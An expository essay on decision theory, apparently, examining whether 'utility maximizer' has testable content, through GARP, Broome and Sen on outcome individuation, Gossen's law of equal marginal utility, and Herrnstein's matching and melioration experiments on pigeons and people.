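Now suppose that for next Monday she prefers yellow to red, green to yellow, and red to green. She holds a ticket for a red shirt, trades it for a yellow one, trades that for a green one, and pays a dollar to get the red one back. If she cares only about which shirt she wears on which day and how much money she has, she is worse off by her own standards. Her preferences are inconsistent even though they concern whole histories of shirts. They would be consistent if she also cared about the trades themselves, as Grace's visitors to Paris care about the trip.

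The amount of detail a utility function can depend on matters more than whether it is about final states or histories. A utility function over histories that include only shirts and money can rule out more behaviour than one over final states that include the position of every molecule.

### Why more has to be better

GARP, the consistency test for purchases, needs the same kind of restrictions. A flat utility function makes any purchases optimal, even those of the shopper whose two fruit baskets violated GARP, just as it makes staying in either room optimal for the robot. Economists exclude flat functions by assuming that more is better.

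The assumption that more is better excludes many more utility functions than Wentworth and Lorell's theorem does, because the theorem rules out only functions that are flat everywhere. For example, a robot in a house with 1,000 rooms, all one step apart, might leave the cellar but stay in any other room. Its policy is optimal if the cellar is worth 0 and every other room is worth 1. This utility function isn't flat, so the robot meets the theorem's condition, but the function doesn't help us predict where the robot will go when it leaves the cellar, or whether it will then stay there. "More is better" requires the shopper to care about every additional fruit, but this assumption can be false. A person who wants two oranges and has no use for a third is consistent, but the test could wrongly count their purchases as a contradiction.

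GARP also requires an orange to count as the same good on both days. If we treat Monday oranges and Tuesday oranges as different goods, the shopper never chose between his two baskets, because Tuesday's fruit was not for sale on Monday. Any purchases then satisfy GARP, even if we assume he always prefers more. Adding the date to the description of a good has the same effect as adding the past to the description of a final state.

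### Preferences that don't change with the clock

A forum post, *What do people mean when they say that something will become more...* (2025), asks what it could mean for AI systems to become "more rational" as they get smarter, if almost anything maximizes some utility function. Several possible answers fail. Measuring how well a system gets what it wants requires a non-circular account of what it wants. Counting how many of the four von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms it satisfies allows only a few degrees of rationality. Adding up the resources it loses by violating them fails because we can always say it spent those resources on something it wanted.

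The post favours combining two restrictions on preferences. They should stay the same over time, because a system whose preferences change from hour to hour will gradually lose money or energy and fall behind its competitors. They should also stay the same when the situation changes in small, seemingly arbitrary ways, because perception and computation are noisy, and a system whose preferences depend on tiny differences is unlikely to satisfy them.

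According to the post, requiring a utility function to stay constant over time isn't enough. Deep Blue is the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Stockfish is a far stronger modern program. We could describe each program's utility function as a table that lists its preferred move in every position. Neither table changes over time, so each program would perfectly maximize its own utility function, and we couldn't call Stockfish the better maximizer.

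The second restriction probably does not solve this problem. Moving a pawn by one square can change which move is best, and a good chess program has to respond to that. To know whether a preference survives small changes, we first have to know which changes are small in the sense of not mattering, and that depends on what the game is about. The twitching robot still fully meets both conditions, because it always prefers twitching and no disturbance changes that preference.

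In a reply, one of the toy theorem's two authors proposes a different restriction, that a reasonable utility function concerns some future state of the world. This separates the two chess programs. If utility depends on how the game ends and not on the moves, Stockfish comes closer to the maximum because it wins more. But the restriction does so only because we already know that chess programs are meant to win games.

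In another reply, the writer questions whether preferences must stay constant. The post's example of changing preferences is someone who prefers to hold a red apple in odd hours and a green one in even hours, which lets others extract money from them. The writer points out that people take the train to work in the morning and back home in the evening, and buy restaurant meals again and again, without being exploited. The writer also keeps cherries, plums and oranges in a fruit bowl and tends not to take the kind they took last. They argue that it is a mistake to ask which of the three they prefer, because their preferences aren't over kinds of fruit. If someone's choices look inconsistent, we may have misunderstood what they are choosing between.

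This may be right about the fruit bowl, but how much it gives away depends on the new description. Consider a record of 20 choices from a bowl that always contains all three fruits, made by someone who judges each choice separately and is never indifferent. The number of possible records that some utility function fits is very different for different descriptions:

| What the utility of a choice may depend on | Possible records that fit |
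|---|---|
| The fruit | 3 |
| The fruit and the one eaten just before it | 33 |
| The fruit and everything eaten before it | 3,486,784,401 |

If only the fruit counts, the person has to eat the same kind 20 times. If the previous fruit counts too, they must always eat the same kind after a plum, and likewise after a cherry or an orange, so the sequence soon starts to repeat. This allows some variety but still rules out almost all of the nearly 3.5 billion possible records. If everything eaten so far counts, no two choices are alike, so no record is ruled out. The reply is therefore a good reason to replace the description in the table's first row with the one in the second, but not to go on to the third.

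### When two outcomes count as different

The philosopher John Broome looked for a principle for deciding when to count outcomes as different. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), he describes Maurice, who prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, visiting Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. These preferences look circular. Maurice explains, however, that staying at home is cowardly when he could have gone mountaineering, but not when he could have gone to Rome. If we count these as two different outcomes, his preferences are no longer circular, because he ranks staying at home instead of visiting Rome first, then Rome, then mountaineering, and staying at home instead of mountaineering last.

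Broome worries that we can do this with any circle, in which case transitivity excludes nothing. One remedy he proposes is to count outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Another is to allow any distinction, but require people to be indifferent between outcomes when nothing about the difference makes a preference rational. On either proposal, Maurice's defence succeeds if avoiding cowardice is a good reason to treat the two stays at home differently. Otherwise, his preferences are circular.

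This lets transitivity rule out some preferences, but only by adding a theory of what it is rational to care about. Broome thinks this refutes the moderate followers of David Hume, who hold that any preferences are acceptable as long as they are consistent. James Dreier tried to defend them with a test that makes no judgement about which reasons are good. In Maurice's case, we would ask whether he prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to going mountaineering. Nobody could offer him that choice, because if mountaineering were on offer, staying at home would mean turning down mountaineering instead of Rome, so he has to answer by imagining it.

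*Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) objects that Dreier's test looks in the wrong place for some people. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for other reasons. She loves skiing and loves Rome even more, but when she is in Rome and could have stayed at home, she gets homesick. For her, the outcome to divide in two is Rome. In fact, dividing any one of the three outcomes removes the circle:

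| Outcome divided in two | Ranking, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| Home | Home instead of Rome; Rome; mountains; home instead of mountains |
| Rome | Rome instead of mountains; mountains; home; Rome instead of home |
| Mountains | Mountains instead of home; home; Rome; mountains instead of Rome |

All three rankings fit the same choices, so we can't tell from the choices which distinction the person is making. The 2017 paper concludes that standard decision theory assumes a description of the options contains everything the person cares about, and therefore can't be used to judge whether that description is the right one. It argues that this calls for a separate theory of how people represent their options, but is not an objection to Hume's followers.

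The same method can make the popular choices in Allais's gambles consistent with maximizing expected utility. Broome suggests that winning nothing after turning down a guaranteed million is a different outcome from winning nothing when there was no guarantee. Suppose the first outcome has a utility of −3 and the second 0, while $1 million has a utility of 1 and $2.5 million 1.2. The gamble in the first choice then has an expected utility of 0.12 + 0.89 − 0.03 = 0.98, so the guaranteed million, with a utility of 1, is better. In the second choice, the 10% chance of $2.5 million has an expected utility of 0.12 and the 11% chance of $1 million has 0.11, so the gamble on the larger prize is better.

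The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two responses to such cases. One is to restrict what preferences may be about, either by rules about which distinctions are reasonable, like Broome's, or by weighing how well a description fits a person's attitudes against how simple it is. The other is to accept that the theory excludes nothing and use it to organise what we know about people's beliefs and desires. This second response may be good enough for describing people, but it means that calling a system a "utility maximizer" does not distinguish it from other systems.

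In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen allows preferences to depend on the act of choosing, including who is choosing. In one of his examples, a guest picks one of two desserts and the host gets the other. The guest takes a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple, but takes the small apple over the big one out of politeness. Sen distinguishes the result of a choice, such as eating a small apple, from a fuller outcome that includes how the choice came about. The guest's choices are circular when described by their results alone, but they can still be maximizing in terms of fuller outcomes. Sen concludes that economists can keep the idea of maximizing but need to change considerably the regularities they usually expect of choices.

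He also points out that people often have to choose before they have finished making up their minds. He counts a choice as maximizing if the person prefers no other available option to it, even if they can't rank all the options. By this definition, the job seeker with a gap in her ranking maximizes whether she chooses music or accounting with a raise, although no utility function represents her preferences.

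How much Sen's approach excludes depends on whether we decide in advance which features of a menu matter. Suppose there are three slices of cake: small, medium and large. A guest could face four menus of two or more slices, and there are 24 ways to choose one slice from each. Only 6 of these patterns fit a fixed ranking of the slices. A guest who likes cake but thinks it rude to take the largest slice, and so always takes the second largest, doesn't fit any fixed ranking, because she takes the small slice when the only alternative is the medium one, but the medium one when all three are there. Her rule is still easy to test, because we can write it down before dinner and see whether she follows it. If we instead wait to see what she takes from each menu and then give each menu its own ranking, all 24 patterns fit.

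## Equal marginal utility as a condition

Once we have decided what a system's utility function may be about, we need a way to check whether the system gets as much utility as it could. Economics has a rule for dividing a scarce resource, such as time or money, among several uses: the last unit spent on each use should yield the same utility. A system that gets more utility from its last hour of one activity than from its last hour of another could do better by moving some time to the first. We might therefore propose that a system is a utility maximizer only if it follows this rule.

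*Marginal utility* is the utility that one more small unit of a good adds. William Stanley Jevons, in *The Theory of Political Economy* (1871), illustrates it by imagining that someone's daily food shrinks by a tenth at a time. Losing one tenth hardly matters, losing a second is clearly unpleasant, and each further loss does more harm until the person is close to starving. So the marginal utility of food is low for someone who eats well, although its total utility is enormous. Similarly, nobody can live without water, but most people have so much that they set no value on a little more until there is a drought.

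### Gossen's second law

The rule is usually called Gossen's second law, after Hermann Heinrich Gossen, a former Prussian civil servant who published it in 1854. (His first law is that the marginal utility of a good falls as a person consumes more of it.) According to HET Website's *Hermann Heinrich Gossen*, nobody noticed his book, and he ordered all copies destroyed just before he died in 1858. By the time a colleague of Jevons found a surviving copy in 1878, Jevons had already published the same rule.

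Gossen stated this condition once for time and once for money, and *The Entwickelung According to Gossen* (van Daal, 2012) quotes both versions. A person should divide their time so that every pleasure is equally intense when they stop it, and their money so that the last "atom" spent on each thing brings the same amount of pleasure.

Suppose someone divides a resource between two uses, with marginal utility *m*₁ in the first and *m*₂ in the second. Moving a small amount *d* from the second use to the first gains about *d* × *m*₁ and loses about *d* × *m*₂, so total utility changes by about *d* × (*m*₁ − *m*₂). This move increases total utility if *m*₁ is larger, and the opposite move increases it if *m*₂ is larger. So if no move would increase total utility, the two marginal utilities must be equal. The same argument applies to every pair of uses.

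For example, suppose a student has ten hours to prepare for two exams. Studying *x* hours for the first yields a utility of 10 ln(1 + *x*), and *y* hours for the second yields 5 ln(1 + *y*), where ln is the natural logarithm. The marginal utility of time is 10/(1 + *x*) for the first exam and 5/(1 + *y*) for the second, so each further hour on an exam adds less utility than the one before.

| Hours on first exam | Hours on second exam | Marginal utility, first | Marginal utility, second | Total utility |
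|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1.67 | 0.83 | 26.88 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.43 | 1.00 | 27.51 |
| 7 | 3 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 27.73 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.11 | 1.67 | 27.47 |

The best split is seven hours and three, where both marginal utilities are 1.25.

The student can find this split without adding up any totals. Jevons pictured a person using up a stock in small amounts, each time choosing whatever seems to offer the most. The first hour on the first exam adds 6.93 and the first hour on the second adds only 3.47, so the student starts with the first exam. A second hour on it adds 4.05, still more than 3.47, but a third would add only 2.88, so the student switches to the second exam for an hour. After ten hours chosen this way, the student has spent seven on the first exam and three on the second.

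When goods have different prices, the rule applies to marginal utility per dollar. As Open Textbooks for Hong Kong explains, if one more unit of a good adds 4 units of utility and costs $2, another dollar spent on it adds 2 units. In an exercise from the "Review And Practice" chapter of Margo Bergman's *Microeconomics for Managers* (2020), Li gets a marginal utility of 20 from a $10 film and 10 from a $5 game of bowling. Both give her 2 per dollar, so she has no reason to change how she divides her spending. If the price of bowling rises to $10, it gives her only 1 per dollar, and she should bowl less and see more films.

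### What a hospital pays to save a life

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky applies the same reasoning to Robert, a hospital administrator from a psychology experiment published in 2000. Robert could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on other hospital needs. Most subjects were angry with him for even considering the question.

Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100 million and supposes that he wants only to save as many lives as possible. His options include:

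- the liver transplant, which costs $1 million and saves one life
- a dialysis machine, which costs $100,000 and saves three lives, or about $33,000 per life
- hygiene training for nurses, which costs $10,000 and saves an expected 100 lives, or $100 per life

If Robert pays for the transplant and turns down the dialysis machine, he could save two more lives and have $900,000 left over by doing the opposite. A hospital that pays much more for an extra life in one programme than in another can save more people with the same money.

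The training costs far less per life saved than the machine, but paying for both doesn't show that Robert is wasting money, because repeating the training with the same nurses wouldn't save another 100 lives. The relevant comparison is between the programmes' costs of saving one more life, not their average costs for the lives already saved.

Yudkowsky concludes that if Robert saves as many lives as he can, we can describe him as paying up to some fixed price for a life, at least when each option is small compared with his budget. Robert need not have a price in mind. He may find the idea offensive and just rearrange his spending until he can't see how to save anyone else. His choices may also fit more than one price. If he accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option that costs more than $600,000, and no option falls in between, then $510,000 and $590,000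 describe his choices equally well. The price also doesn't imply that he cares about money, since a dollar matters to him only because of the lives it could save elsewhere.

### A condition or a consequence?

No writer appears to have defined a utility maximizer by Gossen's law. Bergman's chapter comes close when it calls equal marginal utility per dollar, with the whole budget spent, "the utility-maximizing condition". But it uses "maximizing" to mean getting the greatest total utility the budget allows, and it presents the rule as a way to achieve that. The forum post *What do people mean when they say that something will become more* considers six possible meanings of "utility maximizer", none of which is equal marginal utility.

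This is probably because the rule follows from maximizing. The derivation began with someone who couldn't increase their total utility and showed that their marginal utilities must be equal. Adding equality to the requirement to maximize would exclude nobody who already has the highest total, except in cases where the derivation fails. Replacing that requirement with equality would exclude some systems that do as well as possible and include others that do very badly.

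The rule needs only ordinal utility, even though it compares amounts. Squaring the student's total utility, for example, doesn't change the ranking of the ways to split the ten hours, although squaring each exam's utility separately would change which split is best. Squaring the total multiplies both marginal utilities by twice the original total, so at seven hours and three they rise from 1.25 to 69.3 and are still equal. At the even split they rise from 1.67 and 0.83 to 89.6 and 44.8, and the first is still twice the second. The student's preferences therefore determine that, at the even split, a minute on the first exam is worth about two on the second, but not how much utility either minute adds.

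Gossen's first law, by contrast, depends on the numbers we choose. If the student works only on the first exam, the first hour adds 48 to the squared utility and the second adds 73. Marginal utility now rises at first, although the student's preferences have not changed.

A maximizer's marginal utilities can differ when it allocates nothing to one of the possible uses. A student with only half an hour should spend all of it on the first exam. The marginal utility is then 6.67 for the first exam and 5 for the second, but there is no time to move from the second. Jevons noticed this problem and thought such cases might even be the rule, since the problem arises whenever a good has only one use. He also gave the example of barley, which people may stop turning into spirits when food is scarce. To cover these cases, we can say that all uses that get something must have the same marginal utility,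 and that no other use may have a higher one.

Equality can also fail when a resource comes in whole units. If the student has nine hours and can't divide an hour between exams, the best split is six hours on the first exam and three on the second. The sixth hour on the first exam adds 1.54, and the third on the second adds 1.44. Moving an hour to the first exam would gain only 1.34 and lose 1.44, while moving one to the second would gain only 1.12 and lose 1.54.

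Robert can have the same problem on a larger scale. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, he has $4 million left and can't afford an option that would save 15 lives for $5 million, or about $333,000 each. He instead saves eight lives for $4 million, or $500,000 each. He pays more per life this way, but he may still be saving as many people as possible. To afford the larger option, he would have to cut $1 million from something else, which would help only if that money was saving fewer than seven lives.

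Conversely, a system can satisfy the rule and still do badly. Suppose that a musician gets a utility of *x*² from *x* hours of piano practice and *y*² from *y* hours on the violin, so that each further hour on an instrument adds more than the last. If the musician spends five hours on each, the marginal utility is 10 for both instruments, as Gossen's law requires. But the total utility is 50, the lowest total from any division of the ten hours, while spending all ten on either instrument would yield 100.

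Even when the condition allows for unused options, meeting it doesn't guarantee maximum utility. Suppose every hour of piano practice yields 1 unit of utility, while the violin yields nothing for the first six hours and 5 units for each hour after that. A musician who always picks what offers the most at that moment, like the person Jevons imagined, will never pick up the violin. After ten hours the musician has 10 units, while ten hours on the violin would have yielded 20. No small change would help, because a single hour on the violin would yield nothing.

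Gossen's law compares a plan only with slightly different plans, so satisfying it doesn't guarantee that a plan is the best of all. A plan that satisfies the law is the best if the uses don't affect one another and each further unit spent on a use adds no more utility than the one before, as with the student's exams. The preferences only have to allow at least one utility function that meets these conditions, so it doesn't matter that squaring the function would break them.

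### Fixing the utility function first

When these conditions hold, Gossen's law is a good test of whether a system maximizes a particular utility function. The law doesn't specify which function to use, and if we choose one to fit what the system did, every system passes the test.

Suppose a student spends two hours on the first exam and eight on the second. Under the utilities we started with, the marginal utilities are 3.33 and 0.56, so this is a poor choice. But if the two exams are worth 3 ln(1 + *x*) and 9 ln(1 + *y*), both marginal utilities are 1 and the student couldn't have done better. We can make any split optimal this way by multiplying each logarithm by one more than the hours the student spent on that exam. The twitching robot meets the condition just as easily, because its utility function rewards only twitching and it does nothing else.

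Measuring marginal utility by what people pay leads to the same problem. Alfred Marshall's *Principles of Economics* (1890) describes a man who buys ten pounds of tea at 2 shillings a pound but doesn't buy an eleventh. Marshall takes the 2 shillings as a measure of the tea's marginal utility to him. This may be a reasonable measure of how much he wants tea, but we can't use it to test how well he spends his money, because if we measure every good he buys this way, the last shilling he spends on each will always come out as worth one shilling.

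*The Role of the Instrumental Principle in Economic Explanations* (Hoffmann, 2009) points out that theories of marginal utility explained people's choices as means of satisfying their preferences. If preferences are separate from choices, people can spend their money badly by their own standards, and we can use Gossen's law to detect this. The doctrine of revealed preference rules out such mistakes because it defines preferences by choices.

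Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* gives another example, in which Alice starts with eight apples and an orange. She swaps all eight apples for two oranges, then swaps one orange for two apples and another for three. She now has five apples and an orange, so she has lost three apples and gained nothing. If she likes fruit, no consistent values for apples and oranges can explain these trades, because she gave up four apples for each orange and then traded an orange for only two apples. But a commenter on the essay points out that she may want to get rid of fruit. If an apple is worth −2 to her and an orange −7, her total rises with every trade, from −23 to −21, then −18, then −17.

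One reviewer of the essay replies that this kind of reinterpretation can describe any system as a maximizer only if we use a trivial notion of its resources. Shah largely agrees. Both accept, in effect, that we need some information from outside the system's choices.

However, we don't always need to know the whole utility function. Yudkowsky also considers a version of Robert who thinks a ten-year-old's life is worth five times a 70-year-old's. He would move $100,000 from saving eight old people to saving two children. If we judged him by the number of lives saved, he would seem to have wasted six, but by his own values he has gained, because two children are worth ten old people to him.

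Now suppose that in another programme he gives up one child to save two old people, although in the first he gave up four old people to save each child. If he reversed half of the first decision and all of the second, he would save two more old people and the same number of children. So he is wasting lives, whatever relative value he puts on the young and the old. We can work this out without knowing his utility function, but we do have to know that he wants to save both and that age is the only difference between people that matters to him.

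Another approach is to fit a utility function to some of a system's choices and test it on others. If all we know is that a student spent seven of ten hours on the first exam and three on the second, the function we started with fits, but so does 7 ln *x* + 3 ln *y*. The two functions predict different choices when the student has only one hour. The first is maximized by spending the whole hour on the first exam, and the second by spending 42 minutes on the first exam and 18 on the second. A student who spends half an hour on each isn't maximizing either function. We could look for a third function that fits both choices, but we would then need another choice to test it on.

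## Whether animals and people equalize marginal or average returns

To test a system with Gossen's law, we have to specify its utility function before we look at its choices. For a hungry pigeon, psychologists have an obvious candidate, which is the amount of food it gets. They can calculate how a pigeon that maximizes food would divide its pecks between two sources and compare that with what the pigeon does. The main alternative to maximizing in these experiments is a rule that equalizes average rather than marginal returns.

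### The matching law and melioration

In 1961 the psychologist Richard Herrnstein let hungry pigeons peck at two keys, each of which occasionally delivered food. He found that the share of pecks a bird gave to a key was about equal to the share of its food that came from that key. If *b*₁ and *b*₂ are the rates of pecking at the two keys, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ the rates at which food comes from them, this *matching law* is

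*b*₁ / (*b*₁ + *b*₂) = *r*₁ / (*r*₁ + *r*₂).

Therefore *r*₁/*b*₁ = *r*₂/*b*₂, which means a peck brings the same amount of food on average at either key. Herrnstein, in *Rational Choice Theory*, counts several hundred experiments, mostly on animals, that approximately fit the law. *Entropy-based metrics for predicting choice behavior based on local response to reward* notes that in most studies animals choose the better option somewhat less often than the law predicts.

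To see how matching differs from maximizing, imagine a bird that divides its time between a berry bush and a lawn. The lawn always yields 3 grams of food per hour. Frequent visits strip the bush, so it yields 6 − 4*p* grams per hour, where *p* is the share of time the bird spends there. Overall, the bird gets *p*(6 − 4*p*) + 3(1 − *p*) grams per hour.

| Share of time at the bush | Average return, bush | Marginal return, bush | Return from the lawn | Overall return |
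|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 0.375 | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3 | 3.56 |
| 0.50 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.50 |
| 0.75 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3 | 3.00 |

A maximizer spends 37.5% of its time at the bush, which makes the marginal returns from the bush and the lawn equal. A bird that follows the matching law spends 75% of its time there, which makes the average returns equal. It gets 3 grams per hour, the same as if it never left the lawn.

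Herrnstein and his colleague William Vaughan proposed a process that leads to matching, which they called *melioration*. Behaviour shifts towards whichever option currently has the higher average return. *Melioration Learning in Two-Person Games* gives their formal version, in which the first option's share of choices changes at a rate *f*(*v*₁ − *v*₂). Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the current average returns, and *f* is an increasing function that is zero when they are equal. A meliorating bird that starts at the best division, with 37.5% of its time at the bush, gets 4.5 grams per hour there and 3 on the lawn. It therefore spends more and more time at the bush until the bush is no better than the lawn.

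### Why many experiments can't separate the rules

Most of the experiments use two kinds of reward schedule. A *variable-ratio* schedule works like a slot machine, delivering food after a varying number of pecks. On a *variable-interval* schedule, food becomes available after a varying time, and the next peck collects it.

On a ratio schedule, the expected return from the next peck equals the average return from earlier pecks, so marginal and average returns are the same. An animal following either rule would therefore use only the better of two unequal ratio schedules. Herrnstein and Loveland (1975) found in *Maximizing and matching on concurrent ratio schedules* that pigeons usually do this. This behavior also satisfies the matching law, because all the pecks and all the food are on one key.

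Two interval schedules don't distinguish the rules either. *Matching, Maximizing, and the Hyperbolic Reinforcement Feedback Function* (Prelec 1982) gives a formula that shows why. Suppose the clock takes *d* minutes on average and the bird pecks randomly at a rate of *b* pecks per minute. Each delivery then takes an average of *d* minutes of waiting plus another 1/*b* minutes until the next peck, so the rate of food is *b*/(*db* + 1). The average return per peck is 1/(*db* + 1), and the marginal return is the square of that. Two interval keys with equal average returns therefore also have equal marginal returns, so a bird that matches also maximizes.

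Matching on two interval schedules is weak evidence that a bird maximizes, because other ways of dividing its pecks can yield almost as much food. Suppose a bird pecks 60 times a minute at two keys whose clocks average one minute and three minutes. The best division is 45 pecks a minute on the first key and 15 on the second, which yields 78.3 food deliveries per hour. An even division yields 77.8.

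The two rules lead to different behavior when one key has a ratio schedule and the other an interval schedule. If the ratio key gives one reward per 100 pecks, a matching bird pecks the interval key until its average return is also one reward per 100 pecks. A maximizer stops when the interval key's marginal return falls to 1 in 100, at which point its average return is still 1 in 10. So the maximizer gives most of its pecks to the ratio key and checks the interval key only occasionally.

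Prelec describes a similar game for people. On every trial, option A has a 3% chance of paying, and option B has a 2% chance of setting up a prize that stays available until the player next chooses B. The best policy is to choose A twelve times and then B once, which wins 4.55 prizes per 100 trials. A player who always picks the option more likely to pay on the next trial alternates between them and wins 3.48. A player who matches wins 3.00, the same as a player who always chooses A.

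### Pigeons that give up food

Herrnstein and Heyman (1979), in *Is matching compatible with reinforcement maximization on concurrent variable interval variable ratio?*, tested four pigeons on schedules that paired a variable-interval key with a variable-ratio key. The birds approximately followed the matching law, but they favoured the ratio key somewhat more than the law predicts when measured in pecks, and the interval key when measured in time. The two measures differed because the birds pecked faster on the ratio key.

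According to Prelec, the bias in pecks was about 1.8, meaning that a peck on the interval key produced about 1.8 times as many deliveries as a peck on the ratio key. If the ratio key requires 30 pecks per delivery, a maximizer's interval pecks should each produce √30, or about 5.5, times as many deliveries as its ratio pecks. The pigeons gave up an average of 60 deliveries per hour, or 30% of their total.

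Prelec also points out a more striking sign of matching. If a peck on the interval key yields as much on average as a peck on the ratio key, a bird's total depends only on how much it pecks, and offering more deliveries on the interval schedule shouldn't increase it. In three conditions the ratio stayed at 30 pecks per delivery while the interval schedule offered 90, 120 and then 240 deliveries per hour. The two birds that used the ratio key substantially collected averages of 269, 249 and 271 deliveries per hour from both keys together. They could have collected many of the extra deliveries without changing how they divided their pecks.

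Herrnstein describes a later experiment, which he ran with Heyman, that showed melioration as it happened. One option had a clock that ran all the time, and the other had a clock that ran only while the pigeon was choosing that option. In one condition, a maximizer would have spent no time on the first option, while a meliorator would have spent almost all of its time there. Two pigeons at first spent a quarter of their time or less on the first option, which was close to maximizing. Over several weeks they moved towards matching and lost more than a third of their food. Across the whole experiment, the pigeons got less food than they would have by choosing at random.

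Vaughan (1981), in *Melioration, matching, and maximization*, made the reward rates on two keys depend on how a pigeon had recently divided its time. In the first condition, every theory predicted that the birds would spend between 12.5% and 25% of their time on the right-hand key, and they did. Vaughan then changed the rates so that melioration predicted a shift to between 75% and 87.5%, and the pigeons shifted even though this would reduce their total food. Bland, Cowie and colleagues (2018), in *Melioration revisited*, repeated the experiment and found that most of their pigeons also followed the local reward rates. James Mazur (1981), in *Science*, also found that pigeons choosing between two keys did not behave as optimization theory predicts.

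It is less clear that melioration is the reason. Silberberg and Ziriax (1985), in *Molecular Maximizing Characterizes Choice on Vaughan's (1981) Procedure*, argue that the birds' choices fit a rule of choosing the option most likely to deliver food at that moment, as the player who alternates in Prelec's game does. Under either explanation, the birds fail to maximize their food over a whole session.

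### People and the money machine

Herrnstein put a similar problem to people as a riddle about tennis. A player whose opponent has come to the net can hit a lob or a passing shot. A lob wins 90% of the time as a complete surprise and 10% when the opponent fully expects it. A passing shot wins 40% and 30% of the time in the same conditions. Almost everyone who answered said they would use whichever shot was working better until the other overtook it. A player who does this ends up lobbing two-thirds of the time, and each shot wins about 37% of the time. A player who lobs only 39% of the time wins about 44% of points, even though lobs then win more often than passing shots.

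In an early experiment, 17 people earned two cents for each press of either of two keys, with a wait after every press. The wait was always two seconds shorter after key 1 than after key 2, but both waits grew longer the more often the person had pressed key 1 in the last ten choices. Each press of key 1 took two seconds off one wait but added 0.4 seconds to each of ten, so it added two seconds of waiting overall. Always pressing key 2 meant waiting four seconds each time, while always pressing key 1 meant waiting six. Nobody maximized. Sixteen of the 17 people pressed key 1 more often than key 2, and over 40% pressed it at least nine times out of ten.

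*Utility Maximization and Melioration* (Herrnstein, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1993) then varied the task to find out when people do better. Subjects chose whether a "money machine" on a computer screen dropped a coin from its left or right hopper. In the first experiment, with 64 subjects, the value of the coins depended on the subject's last 6 or last 20 choices. Under melioration, about 20% of choices would go to one side, compared with 86% under maximizing. The averages were between 70% and 80% when 6 choices counted, and between 60% and 70% when 20 did. People came fairly close to maximizing, and closer when the effects of their choices showed up sooner.

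In another experiment, one hopper was always better at the moment of choice, but using it made both hoppers worse. Subjects used it for about 30% of their choices when the hoppers differed in the value of their coins, and for almost 80% when they differed in how long the coins took to fall. The researchers suggest that people find it easier to compare values shown as numbers than to estimate delays.

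To find out whether impatience was the cause, they told subjects in one condition that they would *lose* a cent with every coin that dropped. The impatient choice brought the next coin sooner but slowed the coins down over the long run, so it now saved the subject money. If impatience was the cause, subjects should have done better in this condition. They did slightly better, but the difference was not quite statistically significant.

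In a last experiment, some subjects got hints in the version with delays. Subjects without a hint chose the quick option, which slowed both options down, about 86% of the time towards the end of the session. A hint that repeated choices might affect the speed of both options reduced this to 73%. Telling subjects exactly which option sped both up and which slowed both down reduced it to 40%, but only three of the twelve people who got this hint came close to maximizing. Some who ignored it said they didn't fully believe it.

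Herrnstein and colleagues describe the range of behaviour with a number μ, the weight a person gives to the effects of present choices on later returns. A pure meliorator has a μ of 0 and a maximizer a μ of 1. For the bird with the berry bush, the share of time at the bush is 0.75/(1 + μ). A bird with a μ of one half would spend half its time there and get 3.50 grams per hour, almost as much as a maximizer. So a system can give much too little weight to the effects of its choices on later returns and still lose little. To detect the mistake, we need a task in which it reduces returns substantially.

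### Prelec's argument against value maximization

Prelec argues that we can't defend the claim that pigeons maximize utility by saying that they care about other things besides food. Let a pigeon's utility be any function of how much it eats, pecks and rests. Let *v* be the utility it gains per unit of extra food, *c* the utility it loses through one more peck, including the lost rest, and *m*₁ and *m*₂ the extra food from one more peck on the first and second keys. One more peck then adds *vm*₁ − *c* on the first key and *vm*₂ − *c* on the second. A maximizer makes these equal, and since *v* and *c* are the same for both keys, *m*₁ must equal *m*₂.

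So the utility function determines how much the bird pecks in total, but not how it divides its pecks between the keys. The pigeons on the mixed schedules didn't equalize the marginal amounts of food, so if Prelec's assumptions hold, they weren't maximizing any utility function of this kind, however much they liked to rest.

Prelec finds the same problem with a single key. A pigeon in an earlier experiment pecked 72 times a minute on an interval schedule that made food available every 5.4 minutes on average. By Prelec's formula, it got one food delivery for about 390 pecks, but one extra delivery would have required the square of that number, or about 150,000 extra pecks. A bird that finds the last peck worthwhile at that rate should peck at least as fast on a ratio schedule that delivers food once per 150,000 pecks, and nobody thinks it would.

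The economists John Kagel and Raymond Battalio and the psychologist Leonard Green replied that so little food could not make up for the effort of constant pecking. Prelec (1983), in *The Empirical Claims of Maximization Theory*, agrees, but asks why the bird then accepts the same marginal return on the interval schedule. Assuming that food is more valuable when it is scarce further weakens the case for maximizing. Food would be far scarcer on the ratio schedule, so a maximizer should value it more there and peck even faster.

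Vaughan had also tested birds on an interval schedule with a marginal return of exactly zero. Food items accumulated at a steady rate and each peck collected one, so a bird that pecked often enough to collect them all gained nothing by pecking faster. Six birds that could collect one item a minute still pecked about 65 times a minute, roughly as fast as on an ordinary interval schedule.

Prelec concludes from this that a system has a utility function only if it responds to marginal trade-offs. A utility function here is a single scale of value for whole ways of dividing time, and it can affect behaviour only through those trade-offs. A maximizer has such a scale, while a matcher has a separate scale for each activity and tries to equalize the values across them. Prelec adds that an ingenious experimenter could always use an animal's insensitivity to marginal trade-offs to make it violate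 a basic axiom such as transitivity.

### Leisure, effort and delay

The argument's main assumption is that the bird doesn't care which key its food, pecks and rest come from, and the replies mostly challenge this. Green, Rachlin and Hanson, in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, object that the mixed schedules don't separate a preference for food from a preference for leisure. An interval clock runs while the bird rests, but a ratio schedule delivers food only for pecking, so a bird that values rest has a reason to prefer the interval key.

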